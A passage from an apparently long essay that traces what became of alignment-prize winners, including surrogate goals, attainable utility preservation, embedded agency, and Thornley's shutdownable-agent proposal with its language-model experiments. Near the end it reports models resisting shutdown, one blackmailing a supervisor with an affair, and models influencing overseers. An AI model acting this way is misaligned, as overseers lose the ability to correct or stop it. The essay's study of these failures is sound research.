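To get the new payoffs, the players write "dare" or "swerve" on paper and sign a binding agreement about what each combination will mean. The second player also has a third action, conceding, which gives the first player 8 and the second player 0. The second player would never choose it voluntarily, but the agreement can require it. If the first player writes "dare" and the second writes "swerve", the second player concedes and the first player hands over 3, which leaves them with 5 and 3. If both write "dare", they crash with probability 5/12 and otherwise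 both swerve, which averages −2 each.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld also tested their methods on 50,000 random games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Allowing payments between players made improvements considerably more common and larger than earlier methods did. But a game often has several possible improvements, and payments tended to make any disagreement about which to adopt harder to resolve.

The first experiments on language models came in 2026, more than eight years after Baumann's post. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) wanted an agent to treat a threat to burn $100 exactly like a threat to spend $100 on harming its owner, for instance with negative advertisements. They compared four methods on 101 scenarios they had written. Simply explaining the surrogate goal in a prompt worked badly. A three-step method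 did much better. The model is prompted first to detect the surrogate threat, then to translate it into an ordinary one, and finally to choose a response, with no mention of surrogate goals in the last step.

Fine-tuning (further training on examples) matched agents' responses to the two kinds of threat about as well as the three-step method did, but had more side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, fine-tuned agents changed their behaviour by about 9 percent, compared with 1 to 5 percent for the three-step method. The experiments used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which were old models by 2026, and the agents could only give in or refuse. The idea also depends on the threatener switching to the harmless threat, which the experiments didn't test.

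Surrogate goals have therefore reached testing, the highest level of uptake. Conitzer and Sauerberg work at universities, so interest has spread beyond Baumann's colleagues, but not very far. Oesterheld is responsible for much of the work, and the Center on Long-Term Risk, the successor to Baumann's employer, is responsible for much of the rest. The center's *Summer Update 2026* lists safe Pareto improvements as one of its two research streams. DiGiovanni writes in the plan for that stream, *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, that it remains unclear when agents would agree to such an arrangement. One reason to refuse is that the other side may bargain harder once conflict is less damaging.

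### The learning-theoretic agenda

Kosoy's 2018 essay was a research plan, and people have since carried out parts of it. The publications Kosoy lists on LessWrong include *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (May 2024), *Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory* (April 2025) and *Ambiguous Online Learning* (June 2025).

The first two papers extend the theory of regret to hypotheses that leave part of the environment unspecified. The 2024 paper covers bandits, problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain rewards. The 2025 paper on decisions, written with Alexander Appel, covers a much wider class of problems and lets an opponent choose the unspecified part. Its upper and lower limits on regret don't match, but they are close enough to show in which problems a learner's average regret falls towards zero at a reasonable rate.

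*Ambiguous Online Learning* studies learners that can give several answers at once, such as a forecaster who says "rain or snow". The forecast counts as correct if one of the answers comes true and the rule governing the weather, which the learner doesn't know, allowed both. Kosoy proved that, apart from logarithmic factors, the number of mistakes a learner must make over *N* rounds is either bounded by a constant, grows like the square root of *N*, or grows like *N*. Over 10,000 rounds, square-root growth means roughly 100 mistakes, and linear growth means the learner may be wrong nearly every time.

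Kosoy says that her doctoral research at the Technion in Israel is the same work as her alignment research, so the agenda now has a place in academic learning theory. Most of the extensions still come from her and people her organisations have hired, such as Appel and Pathak. The essay gave the direction and the reasons for it, but the main tool in the recent papers is infra-Bayesianism, which she and Appel developed after the essay won. Experiments have also begun. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) compared infra-Bayesian agents with conventional ones.

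### Attainable utility preservation

Turner's fourth-round entry penalises an agent for changing how well it could achieve a set of auxiliary goals, which can be random. The penalty for taking action *a* in state *s* is:

Penalty(*s*, *a*) = Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|

*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the most the agent could expect to score on auxiliary goal *i* after taking action *a*, and ∅ means doing nothing. The agent maximises its ordinary reward minus a weight times this penalty.

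In an invented example, an agent earns 10 points for fetching something by a short route that smashes a vase, or 9 points by a longer route that doesn't. If it does nothing, it could score 8, 6 and 4 on three auxiliary goals. The penalty is the total change in those scores, multiplied by a weight and subtracted from the agent's points. After smashing the vase it could score 8, 3 and 2, a change of 0 + 3 + 2 = 5. The long route changes only the second score, to 6.5, a change of 0.5. With a weight of 1, the long route wins by 8.5 to 5. With a weight of 0.1, the short route wins by 9.5 to 8.95. Someone has to choose the weight, and if it is too high, the agent will do nothing.

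The formula also penalises gains in ability, because it counts changes in either direction. An agent that acquired a lot of money or control could achieve almost any auxiliary goal better than before, so the formula would penalise it.

In 2019, Victoria Krakovna and colleagues at DeepMind compared the method with their own measure of side effects in small grid worlds. In 2020, Turner, Neale Ratzlaff and Prasad Tadepalli tried it in larger, randomly generated worlds based on Conway's Game of Life, where careless actions can destroy whole patterns of cells. They used four kinds of task and one randomly generated auxiliary goal. The agent completed its tasks with modest overhead and avoided many of the side effects. Success with one random goal suggests that designers may not need to guess which abilities matter. But these worlds are far simpler than the settings where people now use AI agents.

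Turner also extended the theory. He wrote a long series of posts to correct what he considered teaching mistakes in his 2018 explanation, and in 2021 he and colleagues proved that in many environments, most goals make it optimal for an agent to keep its options open. CHAI (2019) described him as a former intern when he won, so he had got into the research group he originally developed whitelisting to join. He has since moved on to language models, and by 2025 and 2026 there seems to have been little new work on the penalty itself.

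### Embedded Agency

Standard theories of rational choice treat an agent like someone playing a video game. The player sits outside the game, sends in actions and receives observations, and nothing in the game can alter the player's mind. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Garrabrant, describes what goes wrong when the agent is part of the world it is reasoning about. It groups the difficulties under four headings:

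- Decision theory: the agent has to consider what would happen if it acted differently, although its action follows from facts about itself that it may know.
- Embedded world-models: the world contains the agent, so the agent can't hold a complete model of it.
- Robust delegation: the agent may build or become a more capable successor, and needs it to pursue the same goals.
- Subsystem alignment: parts of the agent may develop goals that conflict with those of the whole.

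The sequence's main contribution was to show that problems researchers had studied separately had a common source. It offered few solutions. Garrabrant, who co-wrote the sequence, later extended it with two theories. The theory of Cartesian frames describes different ways of dividing a world into an agent and its environment, and the theory of finite factored sets describes how to infer the order of events without assuming which variables are basic. Garrabrant also co-wrote a 2019 paper on learned optimisers, which developed the sequence's fourth heading into a detailed account of how a trained system could acquire its own goal.

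Other researchers have worked on the same problems. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian hypotheses address the second heading, since they let an agent model part of a world too large for it to represent. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans et al., 2025) proposes a mathematical framework for agents that predict their own actions as well as their observations. Each agent treats itself as part of what it is modelling, which helps it deal with others like itself. Both projects have roots in older theories of learning, so it's hard to say how much either owes to the sequence. The phrase "embedded agency" has lasted as a name for the subject.

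### The other 12 entries

Everitt and Hutter's paper on sources of misalignment led to a 2021 analysis of reward tampering, which they published with Ramana Kumar and Krakovna. The analysis uses causal diagrams to show when an agent has an incentive to interfere with the process that determines its reward.

Ryan Carey's entry tried to repair a method of making an agent accept correction. In 2023, Carey and Everitt precisely defined several forms of human control and analysed algorithms meant to achieve them. They showed that one form, which they call shutdown instructability, implies that the agent shuts down when it should and doesn't harm its users. Their work took a new approach to the same problem rather than continuing Carey's earlier repairs.

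Wei Dai asked how to stop a well-meaning AI system from accidentally corrupting people's values, and how to defend people against systems that try to do so deliberately. Because these were questions rather than results, a later paper could address them without relying on the posts. Stuart Armstrong, by contrast, followed his posts on under-defined human values with a full research agenda in 2019.

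| Winning entry | Later history | Highest clear level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Everitt and Hutter, sources of misalignment | Reward tampering paper, 2021 | Extended, mainly by the authors |
| Carey, counterfactual corrigibility | Paper on human control, 2023 | Related work by the author |
| Armstrong, human values | Research agenda, 2019 | Extended by the author |
| Turner, whitelisting and clinginess | Attainable utility preservation | Extended by the author |
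| Kosoy, delegative reinforcement learning | Workshop paper, 2019 | Extended by the author |
| Oesterheld, decision theory | Further academic work on the same questions | Extended by the author |
| Garrabrant, *Robustness to Scale* and other posts | High place in a readers' vote | Valued by readers |
| Dai, human-AI safety | Continuing discussion of the questions | No clear use of a result |
| Kosoy, quantilal control | None clear | None clear |
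| Zhu, several posts | None clear | None clear |
| Mennen, legibility and agents' goals | None clear | None clear |
| Maxwell, ontology autogeneration | None clear | None clear |

Three of the entries in the last four rows are by Maxwell, Mennen and Zhu, the only winners in the first two rounds whom the organisers listed as unaffiliated. People may still have learned something from these four entries.

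### What readers valued later

LessWrong held a vote on posts from 2018 after giving readers at least a year to see which ones lasted. *2018 Review* reports that 59 of 430 eligible users took part and ranked 75 posts, 20 of them about AI. The opening post of *Embedded Agency* came first, and *Robustness to Scale* tied for 15th. Both had won money from the AI Alignment Prize.

Two winners ranked near the top of the vote, which suggests that the judges and readers valued similar things. The first-round entries were too old to be included; Garrabrant published *Goodhart Taxonomy* on 30 December 2017, two days too early. A typical post received only about 17 votes, so a few strong opinions could move it ten places. The organisers thought it very unlikely that this had much effect on the posts at the very top.

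The vote was also less independent of the prize than it looks. Many voters belonged to the same online community as the judges, and the organisers had advertised the winning posts on the same website. A post's popularity may also have influenced both the voters and the judges. The correlation between a post's existing score on the site and its result in the vote was 0.355, or 0.425 without one unusual post.

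Garrabrant's second-round entry provides a small test of this. He submitted four posts and remarked that ranking them by readers' scores gave exactly the reverse of his own ranking by the importance of their insights. *Robustness to Scale* had the highest score, and he ranked it last. He asked the judges to choose the ones they most wanted to draw attention to, but they accepted all four. *Robustness to Scale* also did best of the four in the later vote. Either Garrabrant underrated it, or readers reward something other than importance, such as how easily they can use an idea.

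### Whether the judges found work that needed a prize

The judges seem to have been good at recognising people who would keep producing research, though most of these people already had a job or a project that made this likely. Oesterheld had proposed surrogate goals a year before the prize existed, Kosoy had been publishing on learning theory, and *Embedded Agency* explained problems that its authors' institute had studied for years. The prize may have led to some of the writing being done sooner, as Garrabrant and Kosoy said it did for them, but salaries and grants paid for the later research. Turner is the best counterexample, because he won his first prize for work he did in his spare time, although he was already trying to enter the field.

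Some losing entries were also relevant to later research. Manheim entered the longer paper on Goodhart's law in the second round, but it didn't win. Gao and colleagues cited this paper, rather than the prizewinning post, for the taxonomy. Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium*, about programs that cooperate after reading each other's code, also won nothing in that round. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé later studied safe Pareto improvements in the same kind of game. Measuring how well the judges chose would require tracing all the losing entries as carefully as the winners, but the organisers declined to publish a full list for the first round because they wanted attention to go to the winners.

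The size of a prize was a poor guide to what followed. Baumann and Maxwell received the same amount in the same round, but by 2026 Baumann's idea had an active research programme and experiments on language models, while Maxwell's had no clear successor. The most obvious difference between them after the prize was that Baumann had colleagues who kept working on the idea.

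## What became of the shutdown and goal misgeneralization winners

Of the seven winning entries in the AI Alignment Awards contests, Elliott Thornley's $16,000 entry on the shutdown problem has the clearest follow-up work. Thornley has since published the theorems, worked out the proposed solution in full and, with several co-authors, tested it, most recently on language models.

### Why a useful agent cares about the button

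Thornley's theorems generalise those of Soares and colleagues. They imply that, under certain conditions, the more useful an agent is, the more often it will try to prevent or cause its own shutdown across possible situations. A fuller version of the work appeared in *Philosophical Studies* in 2024.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, explains how the first theorem works. An agent can leave its shutdown button alone, try to stop people pressing it, or try to press it itself. Suppose the chance of a press is then 50, 40 or 60 percent, respectively. The agent compares what it expects to happen if somebody presses the button with what it expects if nobody does. If it prefers what it expects without a press, it will try to stop people pressing the button, because that option makes a press least likely. If it prefers what it expects with a press, it will try to press the button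 itself.

The theorem has six assumptions. The agent's preferences are transitive and don't depend on which other options are available. It prefers a higher chance of whatever it likes more. If it is indifferent between two prospects, it doesn't mind probability shifting from one to the other. It plans by working backwards from its own later choices, and it cares about tampering with the button only because of what the tampering leads to.

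An agent that liked both prospects equally would have no reason to touch the button. But if the agent can rank any two options, this indifference requires an exact tie, and such ties become rarer as the agent gets better at telling good results from slightly better ones.

### Preferences that survive a sweetener

In the post *The shutdown problem*, Thornley argues that ensuring agents never have the means to resist shutdown would be difficult and have drawbacks, because people will want to give them web browsers and robot limbs. He concludes that designers should work on agents' motives.

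Thornley looked for an assumption that designers could safely drop and chose completeness. An agent with complete preferences either prefers one of two options or is indifferent, and if it is indifferent, any small improvement to one option will make it prefer that option. People's preferences are often incomplete. Someone torn between becoming a lawyer and becoming a musician will probably still be torn if the law firm offers another $100 a year. Philosophers call this a preferential gap and the extra $100 a sweetening.

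*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes training agents to have Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories (POST). A trajectory is everything that happens up to the agent's shutdown, and its length is the time until then. The agent has no preference between trajectories of different lengths, but it may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, so it can try to do well in whatever time it has.

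Suppose an agent can collect 1 coin and shut down after one step, or collect 3 coins and shut down after two, and has no preference between these options. Somebody then raises the 3 coins to 4. The agent prefers 4 coins in two steps to 3 coins in two steps, because the lengths match. If it were indifferent between the original options, consistency would force it to prefer the improved long trajectory to the short one, giving it a reason to stay on. If its lack of preference is instead a gap, it still has no preference between the long and short trajectories, however many coins somebody adds.

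Thornley uses "no preference" to mean that the agent chooses at random. This could be dangerous if the agent chose at random whether to resist shutdown, but Thornley replies that a competent agent in the real world is never certain when it will be shut down. Every action leaves some chance of shutdown at each possible time, and actions differ only in how likely they make each time. The table shows Thornley's example of an agent that cares only about making paperclips.

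| Action | Paperclips if shutdown comes after one step | Paperclips if shutdown comes after two steps | Expected paperclips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (probability 0.9) | 3 (probability 0.1) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (probability 0.1) | 2 (probability 0.9) | 1.8 |

Resisting loses the agent one paperclip but makes a second step much more likely, so an agent that maximised expected paperclips would resist. A POST-agent compares the two actions one length at a time, and it allows shutdown because doing so yields one more paperclip at each length. Thornley calls this neutrality, meaning that the agent never accepts a loss to make one length more likely than another.

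The argument from POST to neutrality relies on the premise that an agent with no preference between outcomes won't give anything up to change how likely they are. If a wheel picks the flavour of your free ice cream and you have no preference among the flavours, you won't bribe the shop to bias the wheel. Resisting shutdown almost always means giving up time or energy that the agent could spend on its goals.

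The agent also has to be useful. Suppose one action earns its user $1 now and nothing later, while another earns nothing now and $3 later. The first is better if shutdown comes early, and the second if it comes late. Thornley proves that, under some further conditions, the agent adds up an action's value for each possible shutdown time and ignores how likely each time is. The first action scores 1 + 1 = 2 and the second scores 0 + 3 = 3, so the agent chooses the second. It acts like someone who is certain they can't change their chance of dying at any moment but still saves for the future.

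### Training agents to choose at random

The contest entry already contained the basic idea for the training, which was to put an agent in the same environment many times and reward it for balancing its choices between trajectories. Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024), in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, turned this into a rule. The reward for collecting a coin is:

λ<sup>*a* − (*i* − 1)/*k*</sup> × *c*/*m*

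Here *c* is the value of the coin and *m* is the most the agent could collect in a trajectory of the length it chose. The current run is number *i*, there are *k* possible lengths, and the agent has already chosen this length *a* times. The researchers set λ, a constant between 0 and 1, to 0.9.

Suppose there are two lengths and the agent chose the long one in seven of its first nine runs. On the tenth run, the rule multiplies its reward by about 0.77 if it chooses the long one and by about 1.30 if it chooses the short one. The agent can't remember earlier runs, so it can't alternate. The researchers proved that its best policy is to choose every length equally often and collect as much as possible each time.

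The researchers tested the rule on simple agents in nine small grids. In the main one, shutdown came after four steps unless the agent stepped on a button that gave it four more. The best coin it could reach was worth 2 without the button and 3 with it. They trained 10 agents with the new rule and 10 with an ordinary reward equal to the coin's value, then measured usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of available coins that the agent collects, given the episode length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy of its choice of length, which is 0 if it always chooses the same length and 1 bit if it chooses two lengths equally often.

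The ordinary agents nearly always pressed the button and scored 0.20 for neutrality, while agents trained with the new rule scored 0.99. The ordinary agents scored 0.94 for usefulness and the others scored 0.90. Both groups learned about equally quickly.

The value of *m* may be unknown outside a toy grid. In another test, the researchers stopped dividing by *m* and varied the value of one coin while keeping the other at 1. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 for values from 0.1 to 10, though an agent that scores 0.5 chooses one length about 89 percent of the time. Thornley and colleagues argue that even an agent this lopsided shouldn't give anything up to change the odds, since it could have chosen its favourite length outright.

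Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, tested whether the training carries over to unfamiliar environments. They trained neural networks with two standard algorithms, PPO and A2C, on 976 grids and tested them on 200 new ones. The agents scored about 0.75 for both usefulness and neutrality. They were 11 percent (PPO) and 18 percent (A2C) more useful than ordinary agents, perhaps because choosing at random made them less likely to overfit to the training grids.

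### Tests on language models

A later version of the paper, *Towards shutdownable agents*, reports experiments on the small language models Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The researchers fine-tuned each model on 2,048 written scenarios with four options: a good and a bad short trajectory, and a good and a bad long one. They then tested it on 500 scenarios about different tasks.

Another 500 scenarios tested neutrality in a kind of choice that wasn't in the training. The model could make a later shutdown more likely by accepting a lower score for each possible length, and doing so always raised its expected score. Resisting has the same effects in the paperclip example.

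| Measure | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average chance of choosing a longer trajectory | 0.995 | 0.487 | 0.789 | 0.502 |
| Neutrality score | 0.009 | 0.998 | 0.709 | 0.999 |
| Usefulness score | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.944 | 1.000 |
| Average chance of paying to delay shutdown | 0.620 | 0.297 | 0.418 | 0.227 |
| Share of scenarios in which paying was the likeliest choice | 0.594 | 0.006 | 0.530 | 0.000 |

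The last two rows matter most because they show an effect on choices the models hadn't trained on. But a fully neutral agent would never accept a lower score to delay shutdown, and these models still gave that option a probability of 23 to 30 percent. Llama also learned a cruder tendency than neutrality, which was to avoid influencing shutdown even when doing so would have improved its score for every length.

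In an earlier experiment, the scenarios stated explicitly that a smaller Llama model could delay shutdown by influencing a human overseer. Training reduced how often it did so from 91 to 47 percent.

In all these tests, the language models only chose from a list of options. The researchers plan to try the method on agents that use computers and browse the web. Those tests would give much better evidence about whether the method scales.

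### Objections to the proposal

Incomplete preferences may not be stable. Suppose an agent has the 4-coin long trajectory from the earlier example. It might swap this for the short one, since it has no preference between them, and then swap the short one for the 3-coin long trajectory, which it likes less than the 4-coin one. An agent that noticed this risk might make its preferences complete. Thornley argued in 2023 that an agent could avoid ending up worse off by never choosing anything worse than an option it had already turned down.

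The 2025 paper adds that the gaps are needed only in training. Once the agent is deployed, every option leaves some chance of every length, and the agent can rank all such options. It still violates another standard axiom, independence, which requires that if you prefer X to Y, you also prefer a 50 percent chance of X to a 50 percent chance of Y when the other half of the gamble is the same. People can exploit violations of this axiom too. Thornley replies, less reassuringly this time, that changing its preferences would probably be difficult for the agent and use resources, and that it wouldn't spend more of them to hide the change, so people would probably notice.

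Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, honest work earns $1 and leaves the agent a 99 percent chance of running long enough to earn another $100. Theft earns $2 but leaves only a 1 percent chance. The expected total is about $100 for honest work and $3 for theft, but the agent steals because theft earns $1 more whether it runs for a short or long time. Thornley points out that people can then shut the agent down and retrain it to care about avoiding theft. This is a good answer for mistakes that people notice and can undo, but not for a first mistake that does lasting harm.

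Another problem arises if the agent can commit itself in advance. Suppose it will soon learn whether it has a chance to earn $3 by staying on. It could first build a robot that resists the agent's shutdown only if the agent has that chance. Late shutdowns would then include more of the profitable cases, so the agent's average earnings when shutdown comes late would rise from $2.50 to $3.33. Its earnings when shutdown comes early would stay at $2, so it builds the robot.

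Thornley replies that building the robot would cost something, and that a cost of $1 would stop the agent. By the same arithmetic, a cost below about 42 cents would not stop an agent that gives both lengths equal weight. Thornley argues that a neutral agent would use the cheapest method available, which people could probably spot easily.

The agent might also build other agents that resist shutdown, which Soares and colleagues' fourth condition was meant to prevent. Replying to a reader of the newest paper, someone who appears to be Thornley acknowledged that POST doesn't rule this out. They argued that exact copies would also be neutral, that capable agents that aren't neutral would be hard to make, and that a neutral agent wouldn't sacrifice anything to hide its attempt to make them.

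Thornley and colleagues intend neutrality as a failsafe for agents whose other goals turn out wrong. This won't help if neutrality is as hard to instil as good goals. They expect neutrality to be easier because the rule is simple and anyone can observe when a trajectory ends, but they have not yet tested this.

### Thorstad's and Carey's criticisms

Thorstad thinks the theorem gives little support to the claim that people couldn't shut down an AI system that was about to cause a catastrophe, because in the theorem nobody asks the agent to shut down. Thorstad's dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it alone, but drops it when told to. An AI system might likewise comply with an urgent request, either because it takes the request as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous or because it cares about respecting requests for their own sake. The second reason would violate the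 theorem's sixth assumption.

Both possibilities depend on the agent caring about what people want, and Thornley's proposal is for cases where it may not. Thorstad accepts that agents won't always do what people want, but thinks this is far from showing that they would ignore an emphatic warning of catastrophe.

Thorstad also criticizes the agents' performance. When pressing a button in a grid would give a neutral agent longer to collect coins, it presses the button only half the time, even if an enormous number of coins would then be available. The usefulness score doesn't reflect this loss, because it counts only the coins available in the amount of time the agent chose. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the expected number of coins would be closer to the ordinary meaning of usefulness.

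Thornley argues in defence that agents at work don't choose lengths outright and can still make long-term investments. But the agent in the theft example is at work, and its choice costs its user about $97 in expected earnings. Nobody knows yet how large the loss would usually be, but the researchers plan to measure how well neutral agents perform overall.

In a comment on the AI Alignment Awards results, Ryan Carey raised a different concern, drawn from the 2023 paper on human control. An agent that obeys a shutdown command is safe only if people recognise the danger in time to give the command and if stopping is itself safe, which it wouldn't be for an agent juggling dynamite. Carey argued that researchers should aim directly at keeping people able to recognise danger, instead of assuming that people will keep this ability as long as the agent doesn't manipulate them.

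### The other shutdown winners

Soares expected Snyder's impossibility proof to be useful for testing new proposals, and it helps explain Thornley's. A neutral agent never gives up utility to influence shutdown, so it satisfies Snyder's weak indifference condition and must sometimes violate the sane pure bets condition. For example, if the agent must choose between $1 now and $3 later, and there is a 99 percent chance of early shutdown whatever it does, it chooses the $3, even though that option is worth 3 cents on average and the other is worth $1.

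Designers could reduce the problem by giving each length a weight in advance, much as a commenter on Snyder's post suggested. The weights would still be wrong whenever the real chance of shutdown differed from the designers' guess.

Other researchers don't seem to have used Snyder's result in this way. Neither Thorstad nor the related-work section of the newest paper by Cullen and colleagues mentions it or Nelson's entry. Thorstad does discuss an idea similar to Nelson's, in which an agent treats a shutdown request as information about what its objective should be. But academic researchers had published versions of that idea by 2017, so the similarity is not evidence that Nelson influenced anyone.

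The paper on model-written tests by Perez's team had much more influence. Alexander Turner co-wrote a 2023 paper that used questions released with it, including some about corrigibility and survival, to test ways of steering a language model's behaviour. Perez co-wrote another 2023 paper, which found that AI assistants also tell users what they want to hear when writing ordinary answers.

Later experiments gave models tasks instead of asking what they preferred. In a 2025 study that Perez co-wrote, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. The model threatened to reveal the affair unless the supervisor cancelled the shutdown.

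Thorstad also describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, who gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models avoided shutdown in 88 to 95 percent of runs. Telling them to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0 percent for GPT-5 and 2 percent for o3, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply, so some of it may have come from confusion about the instructions.

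Jan Betley, who received one of the $1,000 honourable mentions, apparently also became prominent in the field. A researcher of that name was first author of a 2025 paper on "emergent misalignment", which found that training a model to write insecure code also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions.

### The goal misgeneralization winners

The three goal misgeneralization entries show less evidence of follow-up work. Ruthenis's 2025 research agenda concerns a different problem from the contest entry. There is no clear sign that anyone has developed Oitavén de Sousa's method of checking an agent against simpler circuits. Nobody seems to have done the technical work that Wentworth found missing from de Font-Reaulx's idea about the structure of human values.

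| Winning entry | Later history | Highest clear level of uptake |
|---|---|---|
| Thornley, theorems and training proposal | Published theorems, a fuller proposal and experiments | Tested, mainly by the author and collaborators |
| Perez and colleagues, model-written tests | Other researchers reused the questions and studied the same behaviour | Extended |
| Snyder, impossibility theorem | Applies to later proposals, but their authors don't seem to use it | None clear |
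| Nelson, incentive for shutting down | Similar ideas in older and later work | None clear |
| Ruthenis, framework for learned goals | Author moved to a different problem | None clear |
| Oitavén de Sousa, simplified circuits | None clear | None clear |
| De Font-Reaulx, structure of human values | None clear | None clear |

### How much the prize contributed

The prize probably wasn't necessary for most of Thornley's later work. Thornley ended the contest entry by stating an intention to keep investigating the proposal, and published the fuller version as a working paper of the Global Priorities Institute, the Oxford research institute where Thornley then worked. The acknowledgements in the first experimental paper thank the Future Impact Group and the Supervised Program for Alignment Research for helping to start the project, but don't mention the prize.

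The contest may still have helped by bringing the work to the judges' attention. Much of the 2025 paper is about violating the standard axioms, which Soares had wanted to see explored further. Thornley thanked Soares, Wentworth and 33 other people for discussion and comments on the paper. But Thornley may have known Soares and Wentworth anyway, and doesn't appear to have said whether the contest led to the theorems being written up sooner.

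The paper by Perez's team already existed, so the contest can't have caused it. The contest more plausibly prompted Snyder to write up the impossibility proof, since the full post appeared so soon after the deadline.
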